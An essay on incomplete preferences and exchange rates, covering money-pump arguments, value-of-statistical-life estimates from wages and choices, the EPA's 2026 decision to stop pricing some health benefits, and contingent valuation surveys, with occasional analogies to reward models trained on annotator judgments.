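Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The standard theory of choice under risk requires this axiom, among others, to represent a person's preferences with a single utility function. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that rationality requires completeness, because people with incomplete preferences can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off with nothing in return.

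Broome tells such a story about the student. On Monday he can stay or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed, so he can only stay or leave by a dangerous one, and he leaves. He never chose a worse option over a better one, yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. Andersson and Herlitz give an example with fruit in which the person also loses money. Someone prefers a pear to an orange but can't rank an apple against either. They choose the apple over the pear, swap the apple for the orange, and then pay a few cents to swap the orange for the pear, which they could have had for free.

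This is weaker than the usual money pump, which targets people with circular preferences. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has a reason to pay at every step. The person with the fruit could have kept the apple, since their preferences gave them no reason to swap it. The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments aren't theorems. They depend on substantive assumptions, and the essay argues that a crucial one is probably false.

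Critics can resist the argument in several ways. A person could make a plan and stick to it, although it isn't obvious why switching to an option that is no worse would be irrational. A person could also look ahead and avoid the first step, but Andersson and Herlitz point out that looking ahead can rule out options that no alternative beats. In earlier work, Broome suggested that a student who decides to stay has also decided against all worse ways of leaving. The student may still change his mind if he disowns the earlier decision, and ending up worse off is then unfortunate but not irrational.

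Broome now thinks vagueness gives a better answer. However the vague comparison is made precise, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. So the student definitely made a mistake in one of his two choices, although there may be no fact about which. Chang instead accepts the loss as part of being free to change direction, since people sometimes abandon one career for another on worse terms than they could once have had. She adds that a person can create a new reason to stay with an option by committing to it.

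### A set of utility functions

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of utility theory for people who can't rank every pair of options. Its utility function gives the preferred option a higher number whenever there is a preference. It also gives numbers to options that the person can't rank, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone which differences reflect a preference. A reward model's scores have the same limitation. Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of the theorems was false as stated and needed extra conditions.

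Economists later avoided this loss of information by using many functions at once. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that if preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

For gambles, u is the expected utility. The theorem also requires the possible outcomes to meet a technical condition, which any finite list of outcomes does. The set of functions is unique in a well-defined sense, so the preferences determine it about as tightly as complete preferences determine a single function.

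With two goods, a simple set of this kind contains every function x + w·y with w between 2 and 5. Here x and y are the amounts of the two goods, and w is the number of units of the first good that one unit of the second is worth. Someone with these preferences owns one unit of the second good and receives offers for it in units of the first:

| Offer | Net gain if w = 2 | Net gain if w = 5 | Result |
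| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | Refuse |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | Open |
| 3.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | Open |
| 6 | +4 | +1 | Accept |

Raising the offer from 3 to 3.5 is a small improvement under every function in the set, but it doesn't settle the choice. The exchange rate is now the interval from 2 to 5. If this person trades only when every function ranks the trade as an improvement, they will give up less than 2 units of the first good to gain one unit of the second, but demand more than 5 to give one up. Incomplete preferences are therefore one possible reason why willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ.

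The money pump also seems less threatening here. Suppose the person turns down 3.5 and later accepts 3. Turning down 3.5 makes sense only if w is at least 3.5, and accepting 3 only if w is at most 3, so no single function fits both choices. They can avoid the loss by choosing so that at least one function in the set fits all their choices so far. After they refuse 3.5, the usable interval shrinks to between 3.5 and 5. As the interval narrows, they behave increasingly like someone with complete preferences, but this doesn't show that they had an exact rate to begin with.

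A set of functions can also rank two gambles even when it doesn't rank their outcomes, a puzzle Caspar Hare raised in 2010. In the first gamble, the person keeps the second good on heads and gets 3 units of the first good on tails. In the second, they get 3.2 units of the first good on heads, and on tails they keep the second good and get 0.2 units of the first. Whichever way the coin lands, the outcomes of the two gambles are unranked. But the expected values are (w + 3)/2 and (w + 3.4)/2, so the second gamble is better by 0.2 under every function. Hare agrees with this result. Others think either gamble is a reasonable choice, because however the coin lands, there is no reason to prefer the second gamble's outcome.

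Philosophers can use the same set while disagreeing about what it means. For Broome, each w could be one sharpening of "better than". For Wlodek Rabinowicz, who defines two options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either, each w could be a preference that a reasonable person may have. If the person is just ignorant of the true rate, each w is a candidate for it, and the interval is like the region of weights that remains after a few comparisons in Zilberstein and colleagues' method. Further questions or reflection should then narrow the interval, but they may not if the person's preferences really are incomplete.

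Another approach gives each option its own range of utility. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, set out axioms under which utility intervals can replace single numbers. In the simplest version, one option is better only if its whole interval lies above the other's. If leaving has a utility between 3 and 8, and a slightly safer route raises this to between 3.5 and 8.5, the intervals overlap, so the safer route doesn't count as better even though it obviously is. It makes more sense to use an interval for the exchange rate instead. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues more generally that no interval representation of value is compatible with parity.

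### Whether choices reveal a rate anyway

Defenders of exact rates can reply that people have to choose, and that their choices reveal a rate whatever they say about it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* argues that any real system will do something when given a choice, and that what it does implies preferences, however strange. But Wang notes that the economic theory of revealed preference assumes completeness, so the theory can't be evidence for completeness.

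In the example above, the rate an observer infers depends on what the person does when the functions disagree. If they keep what they have, they start selling at 5, and the observer will infer a rate of 5. If they accept the offer, the observer will infer a rate of 2. If they pick at random, and the offers are spread evenly around the middle of the interval, a standard logit model will estimate a rate of about 3.5 and treat the width of the interval as noise.

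This arithmetic suggests that a reward model could learn a precise exchange rate from annotators who have none, but it isn't evidence about real annotators. Researchers could look for signs that annotators lack an exact rate by improving one response in small steps. If annotators have an exact rate and choose with some noise, the share who choose the improved response should rise with each step. If they pick at random within an interval, the share should stay near 50% and then jump. But a steady rise wouldn't prove that they have an exact rate, since on Broome's view the case for an option can also get gradually stronger while the choice remains open.

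## Wages and risky purchases: the value of a statistical life

Roofers usually earn more than warehouse workers with similar skills, partly because roofers face a greater risk of fatal falls. Economists who estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) assume that workers have an exchange rate between money and the risk of death, and they use such pay gaps to estimate it.

The idea dates from a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Many analysts at the time valued a death by the earnings it cut short, which implies that a pensioner's death costs society almost nothing. Schelling pointed out that a safety programme slightly lowers the risk for many people, and proposed valuing the programme by what those people would pay for that reduction. In 1976 Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published one of the first estimates from wages. They compared about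 900 American workers in dangerous occupations and estimated a VSL of roughly $200,000 in 1967 dollars, less than $2 million at 2022 prices.

### From a pay premium to a VSL

A wage study fits an equation such as

annual pay = a + b × risk + c × (schooling, experience, region and so on)

where risk is the yearly probability of dying at work. The coefficient b is the extra pay per unit of risk, and this is the VSL. Suppose that workers who face an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year earn $900 more than otherwise similar workers. Then

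VSL = $900 / (1/10,000) = $9 million

Together, 10,000 such workers receive $9 million more a year, and on average one more of them dies. Many studies use the logarithm of pay instead, so b gives a percentage. A 1.5% premium on a $60,000 salary is the same $900.

Thaler and Rosen also explained why a market premium reflects workers' preferences. If the riskier job pays $900 more, a worker who would have accepted the risk for $700 takes it and is $200 better off. A worker who would need $1,100 stays in the safer job. The premium therefore approximates the exchange rate for workers who are nearly indifferent between the two jobs, but is only a lower or upper limit for everyone else.

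### A slope at small risks

In such a study, $9 million is the rate at which people trade pay against risk when the risk is already low, not a price anyone accepted for their life. The rate rises as the risk rises.

To see why, let a worker's utility be u(pay) if they survive the year and zero if they don't. Someone who earns w will accept an extra risk p in return for a raise m if

(1 − p) × u(w + m) ≥ u(w)

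An invented worker earns w = $60,000 and has the utility function u(pay) = pay^(1/150), which gives a VSL of $9 million for very small risks. The smallest raise the worker would accept for a probability p of death is w × ((1 − p)^−150 − 1).

| Extra risk of death | Raise the worker needs | $9 million × risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $907 | $900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,700 | $9,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $211,000 | $90,000 |
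| 1 in 10 | $438 billion | $900,000 |

No raise would be enough to make a worker accept certain death. The large numbers depend heavily on the utility function, but the required raise grows faster than the risk for any worker who gets less use from each additional dollar and no use from money after death. Wage data come from risks near the top of the table, so we can infer very little from them about risks near the bottom.

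This is also why a VSL is not the price of a known person's life. Schelling observed that strangers will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but few people are moved by a tax shortfall that will let hospitals decline and cause some unnoticed deaths. At the other extreme, *Two numbers, one decision*, from the British health-economics institute OHE, warns that climate change may cause too many deaths for a rate derived from small changes in risk to apply.

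A reward model that adds up weighted scores would have a similar problem, although this is an inference from the arithmetic. If developers fit its weight on a risk of death to comparisons involving only small risks, the model will score a 1-in-10 risk as acceptable for a thousand times the payment for a 1-in-10,000 risk, an offer that the worker in the table would refuse.

### Why the premium can mislead

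The calculation assumes that workers know the risks. If roofers ask for $900 to bear a risk of death they believe is 1 in 20,000, but accident records show it is 1 in 10,000, their exchange rate is $18 million but the regression will give $9 million. Presumably the same applies to annotators. The weight a reward model learns for accuracy depends on the errors annotators notice, even though they may care a great deal about errors they miss.

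Researchers can get the risks wrong too. Thaler and Rosen used insurers' data that counted deaths from all causes in each occupation, so some of the "job risk" came from how people lived outside work. Later studies often assigned every worker the average death rate of their industry, which gave an accountant at a logging company the same risk as the loggers. Random errors in measured risk tend to pull the estimated premium towards zero. Since 1992 the United States has kept a Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which checks each death against several records and lets researchers calculate death rates for much narrower groups of workers.

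Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways. For example, they cause more injuries. If a study doesn't control for injuries, its VSL estimate should be too high, because some of the pay it attributes to the risk of death is compensation for the risk of injury. The evidence doesn't show this clearly. *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers studies from around the world. It reports an average of $7.6 million for estimates from wages and purchases that control for non-fatal injuries, and $6.1 million for those that don't. These studies differ in many other respects, so the comparison can't show what controlling for injuries does.

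Workers also sort themselves by how much they mind risk. Suppose half of them would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk for $300 and the other half would want $2,000. If dangerous jobs are scarce, employers can fill them all from the more tolerant half, and the premium will settle near $300. The regression will then give a VSL of about $3 million, however much data it uses from this labour market, although the average of the two groups' rates is $11.5 million.

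People with better earning prospects can afford to choose safe jobs, so many dangerous jobs pay badly. A regression that misses part of what makes a worker employable may therefore show danger lowering pay, which implies a negative value of a statistical life. According to the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, about 2.5% of the estimates it collected are zero or negative.

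Finally, the method assumes that workers who dislike a risk can take a safer job. In a valley where one mine employs nearly everyone, the owner may not need to pay a premium for dangerous work. A regression would then imply that miners put no value on their safety, even though they accept the risk because they have no alternative.

### Speed limits, soldiers and an airport across the water

Some of these problems are less serious when researchers can observe a change in risk or price that the people making the choice did not cause. Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone used a 1987 change in US law that let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In the states that did so, drivers went about 2.5 miles per hour faster on average, and the fatality rate on those roads rose by roughly 35%. In their 2004 paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate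 that the higher limit saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

The $1.54 million figure is an upper bound on the VSL, because a state that valued a statistical life at more than that should have kept the old speed limit. This inference assumes that state governments weighed time against deaths on behalf of their drivers. It also makes the strong assumption that they foresaw both effects reasonably well.

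Kyle Greenberg and colleagues (2021) studied about 430,000 US soldiers who decided between 2002 and 2010 whether to re-enlist. Bonuses and death rates varied a lot during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the researchers could see how soldiers responded to each. They fitted a random utility model, in which the VSL is a ratio of two coefficients, and estimated average VSLs between $500,000 and $900,000, around a tenth of the usual figures for American civilians. Soldiers in combat roles had lower VSLs than those in other roles, as expected if people choose roles according to their tolerance for risk.

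In Sierra Leone, a stretch of water separates the international airport from the capital, Freetown. Gianmarco León and Edward Miguel (2017) studied how travellers chose among a ferry, a helicopter, a hovercraft and a water taxi, which differed in price, speed and safety. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for others, and differences in earnings accounted for most of this gap. Everyone faced the same options, so the comparison avoids many of the hidden differences that arise between jobs. However, people who fly internationally are far richer than most Sierra Leoneans, so we can infer little about the country as a whole from these estimates.

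All of these values are far below $9 million. Some of the difference comes from who was choosing, and some from the design of the studies. Using a rate from any one of these settings as the general price of risk would be unwise.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Averaging many studies helps only if researchers publish what they find. A negative VSL looks like a mistake, so a researcher who gets one may try another specification or abandon the project. Estimates from imprecise studies vary the most, so if only the high ones are published, published estimates with large standard errors will also tend to be large. To correct for this, analysts fit a line relating each estimate to its standard error and use the value it predicts for a standard error of zero.

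Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) found that correcting for publication bias lowers the mean VSL from wage studies by 70–80%, which would turn $9 million into $1.8–2.7 million. W. Kip Viscusi replied in 2015 that much of this drop reflected poor risk data. Studies that used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries gave considerably higher values after correction, and their confidence intervals included the figures US agencies were using. But Masterman and Viscusi (2020) attributed about 90% of the mean VSL from surveys to publication bias.

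That 90% is open to doubt because the method assumes, as the OECD notes, that an estimate and its standard error are unrelated unless selection links them. In surveys, the size of the risk reduction can also link them. Suppose two samples would both pay $50, with a standard error of $10, but one was asked about a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 and the other about 1 in 100,000. (People often respond too little to the size of a risk in such questions.) Dividing by the risk reduction gives VSLs of $500,000 ± $100,000 and $5 million ± $1 million. The larger estimate has the larger standard error although nobody has suppressed any results, and the correction would pull the average towards the smaller estimate.

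The OECD made no correction of its own, partly because no existing guidance on valuing deaths recommends one. That seems a weak reason when the possible bias is this large. The OECD did take other precautions, such as searching for unpublished studies and keeping negative estimates.

The OECD's main analysis covers 156 studies published since 2009. Extreme results strongly affect simple averages. Among the recent survey estimates, dropping the most extreme 1.4% lowers the mean from $60 million to $7.3 million. The OECD's preferred model gives less weight to imprecise estimates, so leaving outliers in would raise its overall result by only about 5%.

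That result is $5.5 million across all countries, in 2022 dollars. Surveys average $5.1 million and real choices $5.7 million, which the OECD takes as a sign that the two approaches measure the same thing. When it separates the methods and includes older studies, they agree less well:

| Method | Mean VSL, $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Wages | 8.4 |
| Surveys that ask people to choose between options | 6.5 |
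| Surveys that ask for a price | 4.2 |
| Purchases of safer products and similar choices | 3.5 |

Wage and purchase studies, the two methods based on real choices, give the furthest apart values, and the OECD does not know why the values from purchases are so low. The close match between surveys and real choices therefore depends partly on averaging wage and purchase estimates together. It also depends on the statistical model. If each recent study counts once, the averages are $5.3 million for surveys and $8.1 million for real choices. Theory doesn't predict an exact match, since wage studies measure what people accept for bearing more risk and surveys usually measure what they would pay to reduce it.

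The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* then adjusts these averages for income. It proposes $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union, $7.1 million for OECD countries together and $2.7 million for the world.

### Income and ability to pay

The worldwide figure is lower because most people are poorer than the people in the studies. Economists measure this effect with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The OECD recommends an elasticity of 1, which means that a country with half the income per person has half the VSL. This gives a VSL of $19.2 million for Luxembourg and about $240,000 for Tanzania.

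The evidence for an elasticity near 1 comes mostly from comparisons between countries. Estimates over time vary much more. Hammitt and colleagues (2019) compared surveys from China in 2005 and 2016 and found that the VSL had risen 25-fold. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* gives an implied elasticity of 3 if rising incomes explain the whole increase. This means that incomes rose roughly 2.9-fold, since 2.9³ is about 25. With an elasticity of 1, income would explain only a 2.9-fold rise in the VSL, leaving a further rise of more than eightfold unexplained. Perhaps people came to care more about safety as China changed, or perhaps the survey answers are not very reliable.

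Wage data from Taiwan for 1982–1997 at first gave elasticities between 2 and 5. After Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) accounted for workers choosing their own combination of risk and pay, the estimates fell to between 0.65 and 0.91.

Whatever the exact elasticity, a VSL measures ability to pay as well as concern for safety. A Tanzanian may want to live just as much as a Luxembourger but be unable to pay as much. An analyst who values each death at its own country's VSL treats one death in Luxembourg as equivalent to 80 in Tanzania. A fund using these values would choose to prevent one death in Luxembourg over 50 in Tanzania, because $19.2 million is more than 50 × $240,000 = $12 million.

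National rates make more sense when the people who benefit also pay. A poor country that spent $8 million of its own money to prevent each expected death would have to give up things its citizens value more, including other ways of staying alive. This argument doesn't apply to a global fund, or to a rich country deciding how much pollution to send across a border.

Governments often refuse to apply such differences within their own populations. US agencies use the same VSL for rich and poor Americans. The OECD suggests that a single value may also suit policies for a group of closely associated countries, such as the European Union. Before 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried lower values for older people in some calculations, and this "senior discount" set off a public controversy. Several studies find that the VSL rises until middle age and then falls, but the OECD advises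 against adjusting for age, citing unsettled evidence.

An AI system that learned its exchange rate between money and safety from wages or purchases would presumably learn the effect of income too. Choices alone can't separate that effect from concern for safety, just as they can't show why richer travellers pay more to save an hour. Developers would have to decide separately how much weight to give each person's dollars. Some economists propose giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall on poorer people, but the OECD found no agreement on whether or how to do this.

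### The EPA's decision to stop pricing some health benefits

For decades, the EPA has used the VSL to compare the cost of cleaner air with the deaths it prevents. In its January 2026 analysis of a new rule for gas turbines, the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency says its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision (EPA 2026). It promises to keep estimating emissions and to return to dollar values once it has enough confidence in the models.

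The EPA's reasons mostly concern the number of deaths and illnesses rather than the price of each. Its past analyses often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also doubts the estimated benefits of cleaning air that already meets national standards. It lists the valuation of deaths among the uncertainties too, with some justification, because VSL estimates vary. But doubts about the VSL would justify omitting only the dollar values, and the turbine analysis also omits the number of deaths.

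The analysis estimates that the rule will save industry a net $34–87 million over its first years, discounted at 3%. It also estimates that emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both particles and ozone, will be 41 to 88 tons higher in 2027 and 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032. Because it puts no dollar value on these emissions, a reader can't weigh them against the savings. The amounts are small, so pricing them might not have changed the verdict on this rule, but leaving emissions unpriced could matter a great deal for larger rules.

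*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, objects that without a dollar value, deaths can't be compared with costs, so rules will tend to be too weak. It adds that earlier EPA analyses did report ranges and confidence intervals, and that the agency still gives dollar figures for costs, which are also uncertain. On air that meets the standards, it replies that the standards are policy choices and that the evidence points to harm at lower pollution levels too.

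In The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*, an EPA spokesperson denies that the agency now values health at nothing, saying that declining to put a dollar value on health is different from not valuing it. That is true in principle, since officials can read about asthma and heart disease in the text and give them weight. But a dollar total includes only what someone has priced, so whoever relies on that total gives everything else a weight of zero. Similarly, if developers leave a goal out of an AI system's weighted sum of objectives because they are unsure of its weight, the goal counts for nothing unless they protect it in another way, such as a fixed limit.

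Even an uncertain exchange rate can often settle a decision. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion and as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply costs of about $600 million. Counting only the deaths prevented, the standard's benefits exceed its costs if the VSL is above about $133,000 ($600 million / 4,500). If the standard prevented only a tenth as many deaths, the threshold would be $1.3 million, still well below the $5.4 million at the bottom of the OECD's range for the United States.

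The amounts at stake have grown since January. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would mean losing about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, in addition to the climate benefits.

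## Surveys that ask people for a price

Wages and purchases show what people give up for their own safety, but not what they would give up to protect a coastline they never expect to visit. Economists call a place's value to such people its passive use value. People can be glad that Alaska still has sea otters without buying anything, so economists can't measure this value from market data. They estimate it with contingent valuation surveys.

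The method became important and disputed after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. The State of Alaska and Exxon each hired economists as they prepared for a lawsuit, and much of the evidence about the method comes from one side or the other.

### From votes to a total

*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey the researchers ran for Alaska. The questionnaire took 18 months to develop, and interviewers questioned 1,043 people across the United States for about 40 minutes each.

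The interviewers first used maps and photographs to explain what the spill had done to Prince William Sound, how many birds and mammals had died, and that no bird species faced extinction. They then described a programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker to prevent another such spill over the next ten years. A vote would decide whether the programme went ahead, and each household would pay for it through a one-time federal tax. The interviewer named a price and asked whether the person would vote for the programme if it cost their household that much.

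Each person heard one of four starting prices, chosen at random. At $10, 67% voted for the programme, and the share fell to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. A yes at $30 shows only that the person would pay at least $30, but the shares at different prices show how willingness to pay varies across the population.

This format gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who would pay up to $50 has nothing to gain by voting no at $30 or yes at $120, provided they think the vote might count and the government would make them pay. If researchers asked for a figure instead, the same person might name a low one to keep the tax down. Carson and colleagues also asked each person about a second price, which makes the estimate more precise but weakens the incentive to answer honestly. Someone who has just accepted $30 may refuse $60 because they suspect the government would waste the difference.

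After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a team working for the US government interviewed 3,656 people about a programme to prevent similar damage in the Gulf of Mexico. These are the votes of those who heard the fuller of two descriptions of the damage:

| One-time tax | Voted for the programme |
| --- | --- |
| $15 | 57.7% |
| $65 | 48.8% |
| $135 | 38.0% |
| $265 | 34.6% |
| $435 | 28.1% |

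A cautious estimate of the mean counts people only at the highest listed price that the votes show they would pay. It puts 28.1% of people at $435, another 6.5% (34.6 − 28.1) at $265, and so on:

435 × 0.281 + 265 × 0.065 + 135 × 0.034 + 65 × 0.108 + 15 × 0.089 ≈ $152

The team's own figure is $153. Multiplying it by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion.

About 80% of that mean comes from the people who accepted the highest price. The median, the amount half the people would pay, lies between $15 and $65, which would put the total between $1.7 billion and $7.3 billion. For the Exxon Valdez, Carson and colleagues originally multiplied a median of $30 by the number of households and got $2.8 billion. A mean of $79, from a better-fitting model of the same answers, gives $7.2 billion.

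The mean is the right figure for comparing total benefits with total costs, whereas the median predicts what a majority would vote for. These studies don't discuss AI, but developers who pool annotators' judgments face a similar choice. Averaging the amounts annotators state can let a few people with intense preferences dominate the result, while counting votes ignores how strongly each annotator feels.

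### Pricing several features at once

A contingent valuation survey puts a price on a whole package. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers instead split the good into attributes, vary the level of each, and have people choose repeatedly between versions. For example, one plan might save 2,000 birds and 10 miles of beach for $20, while a second might save 20,000 birds and 5 miles of beach for $50. People can usually also choose to do nothing and pay nothing.

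The researchers then fit a random utility model and take ratios of its coefficients. Suppose a thousand birds add 0.02 to utility, a mile of beach adds 0.1 and a dollar of tax subtracts 0.01. A mile of beach is then worth $10 or 5,000 birds, so the experiment gives an exchange rate between birds and beaches as well as a price for each. Annotators' comparisons of chatbot responses are closer to this design than to a referendum. But in ordinary preference data nobody makes sure that accuracy, length and politeness vary independently, so the weight of each is harder to estimate.

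### The same price for 2,000 birds and 200,000

Exxon's researchers surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta to find out whether people would pay more for a larger amount of a good (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*). Respondents read that migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and that covering the ponds would save them. Each person saw one of three figures for the number of birds saved each year (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000) and wrote down the most they would pay.

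The researchers dropped protest answers, missing amounts and extreme values, which left 855 people:

| Birds saved a year | Median | Mean | Mean per bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $25 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $25 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Dividing the first mean by the number of birds gives a value of $40 per thousand birds, but fitting a straight line through the three means gives about 5 cents for each additional thousand. These rates differ by a factor of more than 800, and the answers give no reason to prefer either, so the data contain no usable exchange rate between birds and money.

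The individual answers varied too much to rule out some sensitivity to quantity. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the true mean for 200,000 birds could have been up to $37 higher than for 2,000, which would still be a rise of less than half for a hundred times as many birds.

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found a related effect, embedding, in a 1992 study of Vancouver residents. They asked one group what they would pay for better rescue equipment and trained staff for disasters, and the mean answer was about $123. Another group first stated an amount for environmental services in general, then said how much of it should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that should go to rescue equipment and staff. This group's mean for the equipment and staff was about $14. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction, which depends little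 on how much good the money does.

Carson replies in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that a good should be worth less when people value it after other goods, because they have less money left and may already have bought substitutes. This can explain part of the drop but seems unlikely to explain most of it, since few environmental services are substitutes for rescue equipment.

Carson's objection to the birds survey is stronger. The questionnaire also told people that the deaths were "much less than 1%" of the population for 2,000 birds, "less than 1%" for 20,000 and "about 2%" for 200,000. He argues that many professional ecologists would also have seen little difference between these losses. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a shopping mall with losses of 1% and 10%, people were willing to pay considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

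If Carson is right, the people in Atlanta cared about the health of the bird population, not the number of birds. The researchers would then have been asking for a price per bird from people who had, at most, a price per percentage point of the population. Developers could misread an annotator in the same way, for instance by counting the errors in an answer when the annotator is reacting to the share of its claims that are false.

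### The NOAA panel and the tests that followed

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel of five economists and a survey researcher whether courts could rely on the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) gave cautious support, concluding that a well-conducted study could give courts a starting point for assessing damages.

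Their conditions were demanding. Researchers should interview a random sample in person, get a high response rate and ask for a yes-or-no vote. They should describe the programme accurately, test the questionnaire carefully beforehand and choose the more cautious option when a design choice is unclear. They should also check whether people understood and believed the scenario, and ask why they voted as they did. Alaska's survey had already met most of these conditions. The main new one was a scope test, in which separate random groups value a smaller and a larger version of the same good.

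Carson counted 30 such tests in which people were willing to pay more for the larger version. In two large surveys, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one about an Australian conservation zone, people were willing to pay almost twice as much for the larger good. He says the tests tend to fail when the good is a small change in risk or when one programme does several things, such as protecting several species.

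The Deepwater Horizon survey also included a scope test. Some people heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The longer list won more votes at every price, and the survey passed its formal tests. But the longer list raised the estimated mean value per household only from $136 to $153, a difference of $17 for all the additional marine life.

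A scope test checks whether the stated payment changes with the quantity of the good, but an exchange rate depends on how much it changes. If people offer twice as much money for ten times as much of a good, the average price per unit falls by 80%. They may value additional units less, as they do with most goods, or they may not have fully taken in the quantity. A scope test alone can't distinguish these explanations.

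In the adding-up test, researchers value the first part of a good, then the second part for people who already have the first, and then the whole. The values of the two parts should add up to the value of the whole. Carson objects that people must imagine having already received and paid for something before they answer, and that students have failed the test even with coffee and pizza. The students' failure shows that the problem isn't limited to surveys about nature, but it doesn't make the resulting prices any easier to use.

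The dispute continued when Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, reviewed two more decades of research and called the method hopeless. He said scope and embedding were probably its most intractable problems. Whitehead (2013) answered that Hausman had reviewed the literature selectively. When Desvousges and two co-authors ran an adding-up test in 2015, Whitehead disputed their analysis. They replied with a list of his mistakes, and Whitehead (2024) conceded one but said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged. In a newer test, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about Arctic oil spills of four sizes. The result of their main analysis was ambiguous.

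The evidence supports neither side's strongest claim. Hausman's conclusion is too sweeping, because people do not always ignore quantity. But Carson's 30 tests mostly show that people say they would pay more for a larger quantity, which is much weaker than showing that their answers give a dependable rate per unit.

### What people say and what they pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found that people stated 35% more than they paid in the median comparison, with far larger overstatement in a few. In 2020, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt reviewed 77 studies of consumer goods and found an average overstatement of 21%. It was larger for indirect methods, such as choice experiments, than for direct questions about price.

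Choice experiments make people more sensitive to quantity, but this is a weak reason to prefer them. Participants see the different quantities side by side, so it isn't surprising that they respond to them, and they may still exaggerate what they would pay.

Carson doubts that these comparisons apply to good contingent valuation surveys. Many come from experiments in which researchers repeatedly told one group that its answers would have no effect. Others compare pledges with actual donations, but someone who wants a charity to start a fund-raising campaign has a reason to promise money and then let others pay. Neither problem should arise in a vote on a compulsory tax if people believe the vote matters.

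As evidence, Carson cites 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend on travel to a fishing site. On average, the survey values were 11% lower. However, he finds signs of publication bias in these studies, and travel spending can only reveal the value of places that people visit. Comparisons with real ballots are more relevant to passive use, because people often vote on land or water they will never see. Surveys predict those votes well, but there have been few such comparisons.

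If an annotator overstates every amount by the same factor, the factor cancels out of the rate between accuracy and politeness, and only the rates against money are wrong. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state dollar values for improvements in more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses, then divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This removes any exaggeration that is uniform across a person's answers, but not exaggeration that varies with the goal, which would occur if people overstated what they would pay for honesty because it sounds admirable.

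### Paying for a gain and accepting a loss

People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay. The gap was similar whether or not real money changed hands, so hypothetical questions alone don't explain it.

Part of the gap is consistent with ordinary economic theory. A person's wealth limits what they can pay to save an irreplaceable forest, but they could reasonably refuse any sum to let someone destroy it. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be large when a good has few substitutes. If a good has a close substitute, both amounts should be near the substitute's price. Psychologists add that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, a central claim of Kahneman and Amos Tversky's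 prospect theory.

After an oil spill, the public has lost something it already had, so willingness to accept is the appropriate measure of damage. Carson and colleagues asked about willingness to pay instead, because people find it implausible that anyone would ask them to sell a public coastline, and because willingness to pay gives a lower, more conservative estimate.

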